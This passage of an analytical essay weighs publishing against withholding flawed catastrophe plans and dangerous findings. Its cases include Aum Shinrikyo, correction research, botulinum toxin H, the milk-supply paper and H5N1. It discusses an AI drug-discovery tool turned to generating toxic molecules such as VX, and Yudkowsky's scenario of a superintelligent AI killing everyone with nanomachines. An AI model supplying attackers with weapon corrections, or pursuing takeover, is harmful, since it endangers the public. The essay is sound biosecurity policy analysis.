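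It is uncertain whether the deception had any effect. The CISSM presentation notes that it doesn't appear in any available Politburo document or in any account of the 1971 memorandum and decision behind the expansion, and that no informant had ever heard of it. This is substantial evidence against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive because most of the relevant Soviet records are still secret and very few people had access to the programme.

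Garthoff also found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967, which reviewed evidence of a successful American programme and ordered matching Soviet preparations. He never obtained the decree. The United States did have a biological weapons programme in 1967, two years before Nixon's renunciation, so Soviet officials didn't need a false document to be worried about one.

Other causes explain much of the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering and had noticed that weapons attracted funding more easily than medicines. The KGB was telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, and officials distrusted Nixon's announcement anyway. The deception probably added a little support for a conclusion that powerful people in Moscow already had reasons to reach.

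Even a small effect would be a reason not to use decoys. The Americans knew exactly which of their claims were false. They seem to have imagined the Soviets wasting resources on the wrong things, and gave less thought to the possibility that a rival who believes you have a weapon will want one too.

The Iranian case tests the idea more directly because it involved an actual plan with a deliberate flaw. In *State of War* (2006), the journalist James Risen reported that the CIA had used a Russian scientist to pass Iran a design for part of a nuclear weapon, with errors built in so that Iranian engineers would waste time on it. In Risen's account, the Russian noticed that something was wrong and warned the Iranians in a letter, which would have left them with a mostly sound design and a reason to check it.

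At the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking the story, CIA witnesses disputed this and defended the operation as carefully planned. It isn't publicly known what Iran did with the design, if anything, so the case doesn't establish that the decoy backfired. It does show that the CIA was betting that Iranian engineers would be skilled enough to follow a complicated design but not to see what was wrong with it.

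### After the plan fails

Attackers can also learn from failure without help. Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits from among Japan's best-educated young people. In the summer of 1993 it tried to spread anthrax from the top of a building in Tokyo. The attempt failed because the cult had the wrong material and couldn't prepare or disperse it properly.

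A critic who had known all this in 1993 could have shown that the cult's plan would fail. But the next year Aum attacked with sarin, a nerve agent, and in March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

Aum never repaired its anthrax plan and instead used a chemical weapon, which was easier for it to make. The biological and chemical efforts overlapped, so it would be an oversimplification to say that failure with one caused success with the other, but the same leaders directed both, with the same money and intentions. The public learns very little about an organisation with several plans from a refutation of one of them.

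People draw opposite lessons from Aum. Bergen emphasises that a rich cult with real scientists killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space, and takes this as a sign of how high the barriers were. Richard Danzig and colleagues, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), thought that failures like these should worry observers more than comfort them, because a group that persists may eventually succeed. Both readings fit the facts, since Aum fell far short of mass destruction but got much further than anyone watching the 1993 attempt would have guessed.

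### Why repairs are hard

A well-funded and determined group can still produce a weak weapon. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, yet by Bergen's account its mustard gas was weaker than what armies used in the First World War.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that making bioweapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge and organisation. Specialists in different stages of the work have to share what they learn, and managers have to let them. Secrecy hinders this sharing, because a group that hides its work from the police usually ends up hiding parts of it from its own members.

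Attackers probably find it harder to pool their knowledge than a panel of reviewers does, because an attacker's colleagues may not be allowed to share what they know, while reviewers may just forget to mention it. Pita and Gunaratna make the related point that anthrax requires a team with several kinds of expertise. Even the American and Soviet programmes, which had such teams, had to abandon some lines of research.

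A failed attempt may not teach attackers much. If an attack depends on many steps and nothing happens, they learn that at least one step went wrong, but not necessarily which one. Even if they fix one error, the plan will still fail if others remain. This is somewhat reassuring about plans with several independent flaws, but less so about plans with only one.

The obvious remedy for a flawed plan is to find an expert. Zawahiri recognised this in the same message of April 1999, calling it the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes a memo in which Abu Khabab al-Masri, al-Qaeda's weapons researcher, asked his superiors whether they could get more information about nuclear weapons from Pakistani contacts, because he sensed that his own knowledge was inadequate. Both men correctly saw that they needed expertise, but they couldn't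 get it, partly because competent people were hard to recruit and some of those they approached refused. This is one reason it matters whether an AI system could supply the same corrections.

### Which attackers do which?

Lone attackers and small cells are the most likely to waste effort on a flawed plan. They tend to follow instructions as written, and they have nobody to tell them why the result doesn't work. Most never try anything exotic. Bergen cites researchers who find that terrorists prefer accessible, reliable methods, which usually means guns, vehicles and explosives. A trained insider like Ivins is an exception, because he already has the skills and the laboratory, so he gains little from somebody else's scenario.

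Published warnings can inspire organisations that want to kill on a large scale but haven't decided how. Al-Qaeda in 1999 is the best example, though the warnings seem to have redirected an ambition it already had. States can be inspired too, mainly when they take a rival's interest in a weapon as evidence of its value. A government with a working laboratory can act on that inference far more effectively than Zawahiri could.

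Repairing a flawed plan takes time, money and expert staff, so states are best placed to do it, followed by unusual groups such as Aum. These are also the attackers most capable of causing a catastrophe. A flawed plan published as a decoy is therefore more likely to mislead people who would probably have failed anyway than these attackers.

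## Do refutations catch up with frightening scenarios?

People who hear a correction tend to believe the false claim less, but they seldom stop believing it altogether. Catastrophe scenarios are harder to correct because experts often have good reason to keep the most persuasive correction private. Lingering belief matters because attackers are a tiny part of a scenario's readership. Most readers are members of the public, journalists and officials who will never try the plan but may vote, write or spend money because of it.

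### Why detail persuades

A story about how a catastrophe happens can't be more probable than the catastrophe. A pandemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help is still a pandemic, so each detail an author adds either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and people's intuitions often violate it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this with forecasts in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely various events were in 1983. Some students judged an outcome alone, while others judged it together with a possible cause. That July the psychologists put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

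| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

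The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses. The forecasters rated an invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion would make a break quite likely, so people raise their estimate of both happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

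Each person saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who read about Poland may have noticed a route they had overlooked, and could reasonably have raised their estimate of a diplomatic break. On this reading, the other group's estimate was too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. This is the best defence of publishing detailed scenarios, and Tversky and Kahneman accept part of it. They say scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help establish that an outcome is feasible. But the sentence about Poland contained no evidence that an invasion was likely.

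Some of their other results are harder to excuse. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to be over 55 and have had a heart attack. Wrongly, 58% chose the second. When the psychologists made the person over 55 a different man, which broke the causal link between age and the heart attack, the share making the error fell to 29%.

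This habit of mind favors plans in particular. Each step of a plan can sound likely, and each of the many ways it could fail can sound unlikely, even when the steps together make failure likely. Because no single failure is probable enough to make a good story, the author writes the version in which everything goes right.

### How much does a correction undo?

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for people continuing to rely on a claim after someone retracts it. In a typical experiment, participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals. They later read that there was no evidence against the company, but many still tend to agree that it was responsible.

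The most discouraging result on debunking false claims about science came from a 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, which combined 205 results from 74 research reports. They concluded that debunking attempts were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was d = 0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a corrected version with 245 results, it fell to 0.11.

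That average combined positive scores for how far a correction reduced belief in a false claim with negative scores for how much of the false belief remained afterwards. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to go gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, he found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39.

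*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) made the same criticism. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defended the combined measure, partly because only 28% of the experiments provided both kinds of result. Chan and Albarracín also suspected that researchers who study corrections avoid publishing the ones that fail. But they agreed that corrections have an effect, which they estimated at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the original study's main results from its data and code, though some robustness checks gave different results.

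Corrections of false scientific claims work, moderately and incompletely. The exact figures deserve little weight, and Simmons advises against citing any of them because the underlying studies are so different. The dispute is also a small example of a contested scientific claim spreading through later papers. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 later papers that cited the 2023 study as evidence that corrections do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracín counted six in the same set.

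Corrections seem to work less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between correction and belief when researchers had invented the false claim, but only 0.14 when the claim was already circulating. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't entirely remove a false claim's effect. Corrections were weaker when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction.

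A catastrophe scenario can easily meet all three conditions. A respected researcher might publish it, newspapers might repeat it, and the specialist who knows the flaw might hear of the scenario only months later. Fear may add to the problem. In the first study of *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative messages about equally, but the negative ones had affected people more to begin with, so more of their influence remained. None of this research tested catastrophe scenarios directly.

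Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from whoever made the false claim. This suggests that an author who learns of a fatal flaw in a scenario is probably the best person to announce it. The author can do so without explaining the flaw, although that makes the announcement less convincing.

### A public claim and a private rebuttal

People accept a retraction more readily when it offers another explanation. In the waterworks story, they need another cause for the fish deaths. Without one, they may keep the chemicals in their account of what happened because the story makes no sense otherwise. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reviews this evidence and adds that the retracted claim often keeps some influence even when the alternative is good.

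Detail helps too. Chan recommends detailed corrections in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*. But explaining how the mistake arose doesn't seem to make a correction more effective. In the two experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, telling people whether a false claim began as a lie or an honest error worked no better than simply calling it false.

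The most convincing way to refute a flawed plan is to explain why it would fail. Someone who knows that the plan frightened a competent biologist will want to know what the biologist missed. But unless the plan is physically impossible, that explanation may show an attacker how to fix it. An expert who withholds the explanation can say only that the plan wouldn't work, which to a worried reader sounds much like official reassurance.

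The public therefore sees the claim but not the rebuttal. Journals can cause a similar imbalance when they print an alarming discovery but hold back the data needed to check it, as one did with a botulinum toxin in 2013. Officials with access to classified advice may know that a famous scenario would fail but be unable to tell voters why they aren't spending money to guard against it.

Experts also stay quiet for less admirable reasons. Refuting somebody else's scenario takes time and brings little recognition, and a specialist who calls a plan unworkable will look foolish, or worse, if someone carries it out. When an expert says nothing, a journalist can't tell which of these motives is responsible, or whether the expert looked for a flaw and found none.

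Public silence is therefore much weaker evidence that a plan would work than the silence of the ten reviewers in the earlier example, who mentioned any flaw they saw. A reader who assumes that experts always point out flaws publicly will be far too frightened.

If experts publicly refute the hopeless plans and decline to comment on the rest, attackers can concentrate on those that remain. Experts could avoid this by never commenting on any plan, but then the public would not get the corrections that are safe to give.

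A trusted expert can partly correct a false claim without giving reasons. Hey and colleagues gave 435 people a version of the waterworks story in which either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger made the original claim, and one or the other retracted it. A more credible retraction had more effect, but only when readers learned its source before reading it. The credibility of the original claim mattered in the same way. A national laboratory that says a plan would fail, without explaining why, can therefore expect some people to believe it, but persuading them will be harder if a famous scientist proposed the plan.

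### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally helped chemists avoid toxic molecules. While preparing a conference presentation on how people might misuse the company's technology, the team set the software to look for toxic molecules instead.

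According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 substances in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new, potentially toxic molecules. Urbina found it surreal that the work was so similar to ordinary drug discovery.

The result was a warning about how little effort it took to redirect a commercial tool, but it didn't show that the 40,000 predicted molecules would work as weapons. A predicted molecule may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make in useful quantities, and an attacker would still have to produce it and deliver it to victims. Aum Shinrikyo didn't need a new molecule, since chemists had known about sarin for half a century, and the cult still fell far short of the mass killing it wanted.

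Some retellings repeated the number without the qualifications. Tech Brew gave its 2022 article an accurate headline, *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find*, but wrote in the opening paragraph that the algorithms can easily be turned to developing "bioweapons". This error changes the scale of the danger, because some germs spread from person to person, while a nerve agent doesn't multiply. Analytics India Magazine explained that the new molecules were only predicted to be more toxic than known agents, but a reader scrolling past would see only the version in the article's web address, in which the model found 40,000 biochemical weapons.

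Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents* raised only a general doubt, suggesting that the AI could have got it wrong and that perhaps none of the compounds was toxic. That goes too far, because the list included VX, which is among the most toxic substances ever made. The doubt is reasonable for the new molecules, but it leaves open how many of them are not toxic.

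A chemist who wanted to settle the matter would have to separate the dangerous molecules on the list from the harmless ones. That would be weapons research, and publishing the results would give an attacker a much shorter and better list. A responsible public reply can say little more than "most of these would probably be useless", which is much less memorable than 40,000 molecules in six hours.

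### Diamondoid bacteria

Experts had no such reason for restraint with a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky made well known among people worried about AI. In it, a superintelligent AI uses simple molecular machines to build better ones, until it has tiny self-copying devices made of diamond-like material and can kill everyone. Yudkowsky called these devices "diamondoid bacteria".

The "diamondoid bacteria" scenario is no use to a human attacker. Anyone able to build such machines would already know far more than the critics, so critics can explain the scientific problems in full. Even so, the public correction took a while. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the essay that did most to supply it, came out in September 2023. titotal traced the first online use of the phrase to a tweet of September 2021, but the scenario was about a decade old by then.

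The critic, a computational physicist who worked on nanoscale simulations, claimed no special expertise in this technology and consulted Philip Moriarty, a professor at the University of Nottingham, about the experimental side. The essay examined diamond mechanosynthesis, the proposed technique of building diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically, and found research on it "fairly dead". It also criticised the name. Bacteria are real and familiar, so calling hypothetical machines bacteria helps readers picture them but has no bearing on how hard they would be to build.

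In replies to titotal's essay on LessWrong, one reader said that at least two private companies were still pursuing the research. Another called the scenario a version of "grey goo", a fear dating from 1986 about runaway self-copying machines. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had coined a phrase but hadn't invented the ideas behind it. These replies narrow the criticism but don't show that the machines would work. Slow progress by a few human researchers also doesn't prove that a superintelligence couldn't build them.

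Yudkowsky's defenders gave the broader answer that the nanobots were only an illustration. They argued that, as in the comparison with Magnus Carlsen, the stronger side would win whether or not anyone could name the winning move. The logic is sound, because if the case for worry rests on the general argument, it still stands when the nanobot scenario fails.

But then the nanobots should not have made anyone more worried than the general argument did. If removing them would leave readers less afraid, readers were treating the example as evidence, and its weakness should lower their estimate of the risk. Authors can't fairly use a vivid scenario to convince sceptics and then call it just an illustration when a physicist objects. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the Poland experiment to warn that extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable, and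 he invited readers to count how many details their favourite futurist adds.

The essay seems to have had some effect. titotal believed that Yudkowsky had stopped using the phrase while the essay was in progress, though others continued. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares told the story of Sable and its virus, which gave readers who had found the nanobots absurd a different example for the same conclusion.

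Fear of grey goo persisted after the engineer who introduced the term argued that the scenario was unlikely. In 2004, K. Eric Drexler said he wished he had never used the term, and argued that runaway self-replicating machines were unnecessary and unlikely. Seven years later, a group called Individuals Tending Toward the Savage claimed responsibility for at least two bomb attacks on researchers in Mexico. IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotech terrorists apparently don't know what nanotechnology is* reports that the group expressed fears in its manifesto that nanoparticles would reproduce uncontrollably and destroy life on Earth. The group was hostile to modern technology in general, however, and might have attacked someone anyway.

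## What happened when biologists published or withheld alarming findings?

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish or withhold real discoveries. In two well-known cases, people outside the group that raised the alarm knew, or could quickly find out, that the danger was smaller than it looked. In three others, the finding was sound, and people disputed who would use it.

### Botulinum toxin H

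Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and governments have long worried that someone might use it as a weapon. By 2013 doctors had antitoxins for all seven known types. That October, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found an eighth, type H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, none of the available antitoxins had worked against it in mice.

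The team feared that anyone with the toxin's genetic sequence could make it before doctors had a treatment. Their two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* described the discovery but left out the sequence, which the journal normally requires authors to deposit in a public database. They planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin was ready. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had chosen to withhold findings for security reasons. He saw no harm in the secrecy apart from the delay.

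In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) called the decision an example of responsible scientific publishing. They also stated as fact that no countermeasures to the toxin were available. But they asked how the data would reach responsible scientists who could confirm the work and develop treatments, which turned out to be the important question.

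Several laboratories were well placed to do both, and some had been trying for years. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the strain, the living bacteria that make the toxin, in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from several federal agencies. An Army scientist who attended recalled that they all wanted the strain to test whether stockpiled treatments would work. That September Michael Kurilla, a biodefence official at the National Institutes of Health, warned Arnon that if the talks stayed unproductive, "I will simply declare defeat". The CDC didn't receive the strain until January 2014.

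Within the year, scientists found that the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile protected mice from the toxin, and tests on nerve cells gave the same result. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, the CDC's Robert Tauxe explained that the toxin seemed to be a natural hybrid of two known types, and that it resembled one of them closely enough for existing antitoxin to work against it. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published a full study in June 2015.

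Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin, which might have been less potent by then. She called this a guess at why they had found the opposite. If she was right, the alarm came from weak antitoxin, and a laboratory with a different product could have discovered the mistake in 2011.

The mistake did harm even though nobody attacked anyone. People set about developing a new antitoxin for a toxin that an existing one could neutralise. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Hannover, complained to NPR that laboratories elsewhere couldn't identify patients poisoned by the new toxin without at least part of its sequence. When he asked Arnon for the data, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would give anyone a usable weapon.

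### What a critic could see from outside

Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years, also asked for the strain or the sequence and got neither, but he found reasons for doubt in what the team had published. In a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), he questioned whether anyone had confirmed that the team's antitoxins were effective and argued that some of the team's own results pointed to a hybrid of known types.

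Both points anticipated what the CDC later reported. Johnson's letter is good evidence that publishing part of a finding can attract useful criticism, since he would have had nothing to criticise if the Californians had published nothing. But he could only raise doubts, because settling the question required the bacteria. The CDC had known enough to ask for them two years before the papers appeared.

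Some people thought the team should have waited. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* quotes the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who asked why the team hadn't held the papers back until it had an antitoxin and then released everything at once. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately would be too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and suggested publishing in full after a year or two. Under either proposal, unless other laboratories had obtained the strain in the meantime, the team would have been waiting for a treatment that the government already had in storage.

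### Who wanted the sequence kept secret?

The journal's editors wrote that the authors had consulted many government agencies and "received approval" to publish the papers without the sequence. Hooper told Scientific American that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan if the agencies hadn't given their opinions.

Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services, that government officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or block them, and hadn't recommended withholding the sequence. In January 2013, Korch had told Arnon that the experts who had looked at the available information wanted him to publish.

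The California department had told journalists that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. It withdrew this claim in April 2014 and said it regretted the error. A newspaper had also quoted Arnon as saying that federal recommendations about the risks were clear, but he called the quotation "bogus" in an email to the journal's editors and asked them to correct anyone who repeated it. According to Hooper, withholding the sequence had been Arnon's idea.

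Arnon worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, so he encouraged the journal's editors to write an editorial saying that secrecy was the right course. He hoped to rely on the editors' judgement, which was itself based on what they took to be the government's. Only the discoverers had tested the toxin, and the federal agencies had not agreed that the sequence had to stay secret. But a reader in 2013 would have counted the discoverers, a leading journal and several federal agencies as agreeing that it did.

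### Keim's criticism

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, co-wrote the 2013 editorial that praised the decision. In a commentary published with the 2015 study, he still credited the Californians with noticing a possible danger and acting on it without orders. He also thought the journal had found a sensible way to warn people without giving attackers the data.

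Keim and others thought the team could have given other laboratories the strain sooner, perhaps before publishing anything, and could have shared the sequence with them under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. He wrote that it is unethical to impede research competitors for "personal, professional or commercial motives" when public health is at stake. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a deadline could force its release.

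The department replied that it didn't usually identify agents that might matter to national security. It said it had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat, and had since handed control of the strain to the federal government. This is a fair account of a state health department facing an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't address Keim's objection, because the lack of an immediate threat is also a good reason to let somebody else check the result.

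Keim's position is strong because other laboratories needed the strain whatever the tests showed. They needed it to find out that an existing antitoxin worked, and they would have needed it to develop a new one if none had. The main objection is that the strain could leak from any additional laboratory that held it, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a trusted insider. Still, the laboratories asking for this strain already worked with other deadly botulinum toxins, so sending it to them would have added little risk.

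Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually published the sequence in December 2014, when apparently nobody had yet published evidence that any antitoxin worked. They knew the CDC's preliminary results, so they had good grounds to think publishing it was safe, but an outsider might have concluded that the government had released the recipe for an untreatable poison.

Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls toxin H "a false alarm", which is slightly too strong, because *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* (2018) reports that existing antitoxins neutralise it considerably less efficiently than they do the standard types. The Californians had noticed a real difference, but they wrongly concluded that no treatment would work and made it very hard for anyone else to correct them.

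### An attack on the milk supply

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper that was closer to a catastrophe scenario than the previous case. They modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply, and estimated that it could poison hundreds of thousands of people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted the paper and planned to publish it in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal not to, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists".

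According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, the objection surprised Wein. The previous autumn he had discussed the work with the department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. A health department official then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back, and assumed that nobody minded. How much he could infer from that silence depended on whether anyone had read the paper, as with the ten silent reviewers in the earlier model.

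The journal agreed to delay the paper, but in the meantime the *New York Times* printed an opinion article by Wein about the same attack. For several weeks, the public had the frightening conclusion without the paper that set out its assumptions.

After meeting officials, the Academy published the paper without substantive changes, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*. Its president, Bruce Alberts, supported publication mainly because he thought the paper contained nothing important to a terrorist that wasn't already on the internet, and that open analysis could make the country safer. Many of the government's rules for protecting food were voluntary, so a public warning might persuade more companies to follow them. The department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

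Alberts's first reason addressed the fear that the paper would give terrorists new information, but not attention hazard. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association objected that such debates tend to end once somebody says that terrorists already know it all, even though the person who gets the idea might be a disturbed member of the public. His evidence was about copycat crimes such as carjacking. The research he quoted found that publicity mainly affects how criminals commit crimes and has less effect on whether they want to, which fits what happened with al-Qaeda. According to the same research, nobody knew exactly how media coverage and copycat crime were related.

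### The safeguards Wein couldn't see

The Academy learned in its talks with officials that milk processors had improved their safeguards since the attacks of September 2001. Alberts acknowledged that the country might therefore be safer than the paper estimated. Wein likewise told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the changes might mean his casualty figures should be lower.

Detlefsen claimed that much more had been done out of public view. He said that the FDA had raised this scenario with the industry in 2002, and that government scientists had studied a version of it in the 1950s and judged the threat to milk negligible. Wein had used research on other foods to estimate how well ordinary processing would protect consumers. Studies using milk were more reassuring, but as Detlefsen admitted, they weren't public, so Wein couldn't have found them in the literature.

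In a rejoinder hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, biological weapons historian Milton Leitenberg and security analyst George Smith cited an internal document showing that processors had quietly strengthened a safeguard about a year earlier. The industry had already largely carried out one of Wein's two main recommendations. Leitenberg and Smith also doubted that any known terrorist group had the skills the attack required.

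Their most striking claim was that the true toll could be as little as a billionth of the estimate in Wein's paper. The paper acknowledged that three of its basic assumptions might each be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, and Leitenberg and Smith multiplied these factors together (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Their figure is the extreme case, in which all three assumptions are too pessimistic by the full amount. If the errors were independent and each was typically a thousandfold, the combined error would typically be about 160,000-fold. A model that uncertain can still be used to identify which safeguard matters most, but its casualty figure means very little.

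The *New York Times* turned down Leitenberg and Smith's reply because the paper didn't publish rebuttals on its opinion page. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers around the world that had carried the original story.

None of this proves that milk was safe. The dairy industry had an obvious interest in saying it was, and outsiders couldn't check the studies because they weren't allowed to read them. At the workshop where Detlefsen spoke, David Acheson of the FDA said the agency's assessments had raised concerns about this kind of attack. The officials and companies with the most information had reduced the danger, but they hadn't all concluded that it was gone.

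In the autumn of 2004, Wein met the people who knew about the safeguards, so a better exchange was possible then. Detlefsen says that he and others pointed out the paper's flaws to Wein, though he doesn't say when. Either nobody mentioned the improvements at those meetings or the information didn't change the paper. The Academy learned of them only after the journal was about to publish and the government had a reason to explain itself. That is a point in favour of openness, although sending the industry a draft with a firm publication date might have had the same effect.

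### When the finding is real

In the three remaining cases, critics didn't need to ask whether the experiment had worked. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses such cases to support three principles for handling dangerous information, and begins with mousepox. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus and that the altered form killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some people feared their paper would help someone make a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine.

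The scientists published their result. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper created a new risk without any benefit. A second Australian group argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, a skilled attacker could learn less from the paper than people feared, but the paper was also less useful as a warning. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that defenders couldn't rely on a vaccine alone, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

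Experts could pool their opinions about whether a similar change would have the same effect in smallpox, but this could provide only limited help because nobody could responsibly run the test.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was more intense. By 2018 the virus had killed more than half of the 860 people with confirmed infections, but it still didn't spread reliably from person to person. In 2011 two groups, one led by Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reported that they had altered the virus to spread among ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. The government's biosecurity advisory board feared that someone would release such a virus, deliberately or by accident, and recommended removing the genetic details from the papers.

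Several months later the board learned that, under export controls and other rules, the papers had to be published in full or not at all. The researchers also briefed the board and clarified their manuscripts. In 2012 the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared that spring and summer.

These votes support openness less strongly than they seem to, because the board had wanted a compromise but couldn't get one. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) traces the problem to a 1985 American policy under which the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in ordinary laboratories and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Still, the briefing may have changed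 some minds, which is what a private review is supposed to do.

The best argument for publishing was that scientists who monitor wild bird flu would know which changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues made this point by treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Withholding the details hinders a terrorist but also makes it easier for a natural pandemic to develop unnoticed. Toxin H didn't involve this trade-off, at least between the public and the specialists, because a few laboratories could have done the urgent work without anyone else seeing the sequence.

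The question came up again in January 2018, when a journal published a demonstration that scientists could make horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. Critics asked why anyone had published it. Lewis and colleagues cite the paper as perhaps the latest sign that existing oversight sometimes fails, and argue that such decisions are best made early. Even if a journal later withholds the method, the idea itself remains a hazard.

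### Who should have been in the room?

Arturo Casadevall, who edited a microbiology journal and sat on the biosecurity advisory board, told NPR in 2014 that journals were handling these papers case by case and lacked the expertise to do it well. He and several other editors wanted a national board to assess papers for security risks. The botulinum researchers hadn't consulted the existing advisory board.

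A board needs the right members as well as authority. Vogel (2016), in *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts*, argues for involving intelligence analysts more in these evaluations and giving them a wider range of social, material and intellectual resources. The milk case shows why this might help. A lawyer at a trade association knew what dairies had changed the year before, but a panel of distinguished microbiologists could have read Wein's paper closely without knowing it.

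### Pooling, restraint and the cases nobody hears about

The toxin H case supports pooling more strongly than the other cases do, but mainly pooling among specialists. Giving the strain to the CDC in 2011 would probably have ended the scare before the public heard about it. The milk case supports consulting the people who run the system under attack. It also gives some support to publication, because the prospect of publication helped reveal the safeguards.

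The mousepox and horsepox cases are better arguments for restraint. In both, the experiment had worked, no outsider could offer a simple correction, and the worst possible outcome was the return of smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think disclosure should meet a higher standard when so much is at stake. They see toxin H more as a potential weapon of terror than as a threat to civilisation. The H5N1 case supports restraint if the main danger is a human attacker or a careless laboratory, and openness if the main danger is the wild virus.

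Two of these five fears turned out to be exaggerated, but five cases are too few to estimate how often alarming findings are less dangerous than they appear. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember them for the arguments they caused.

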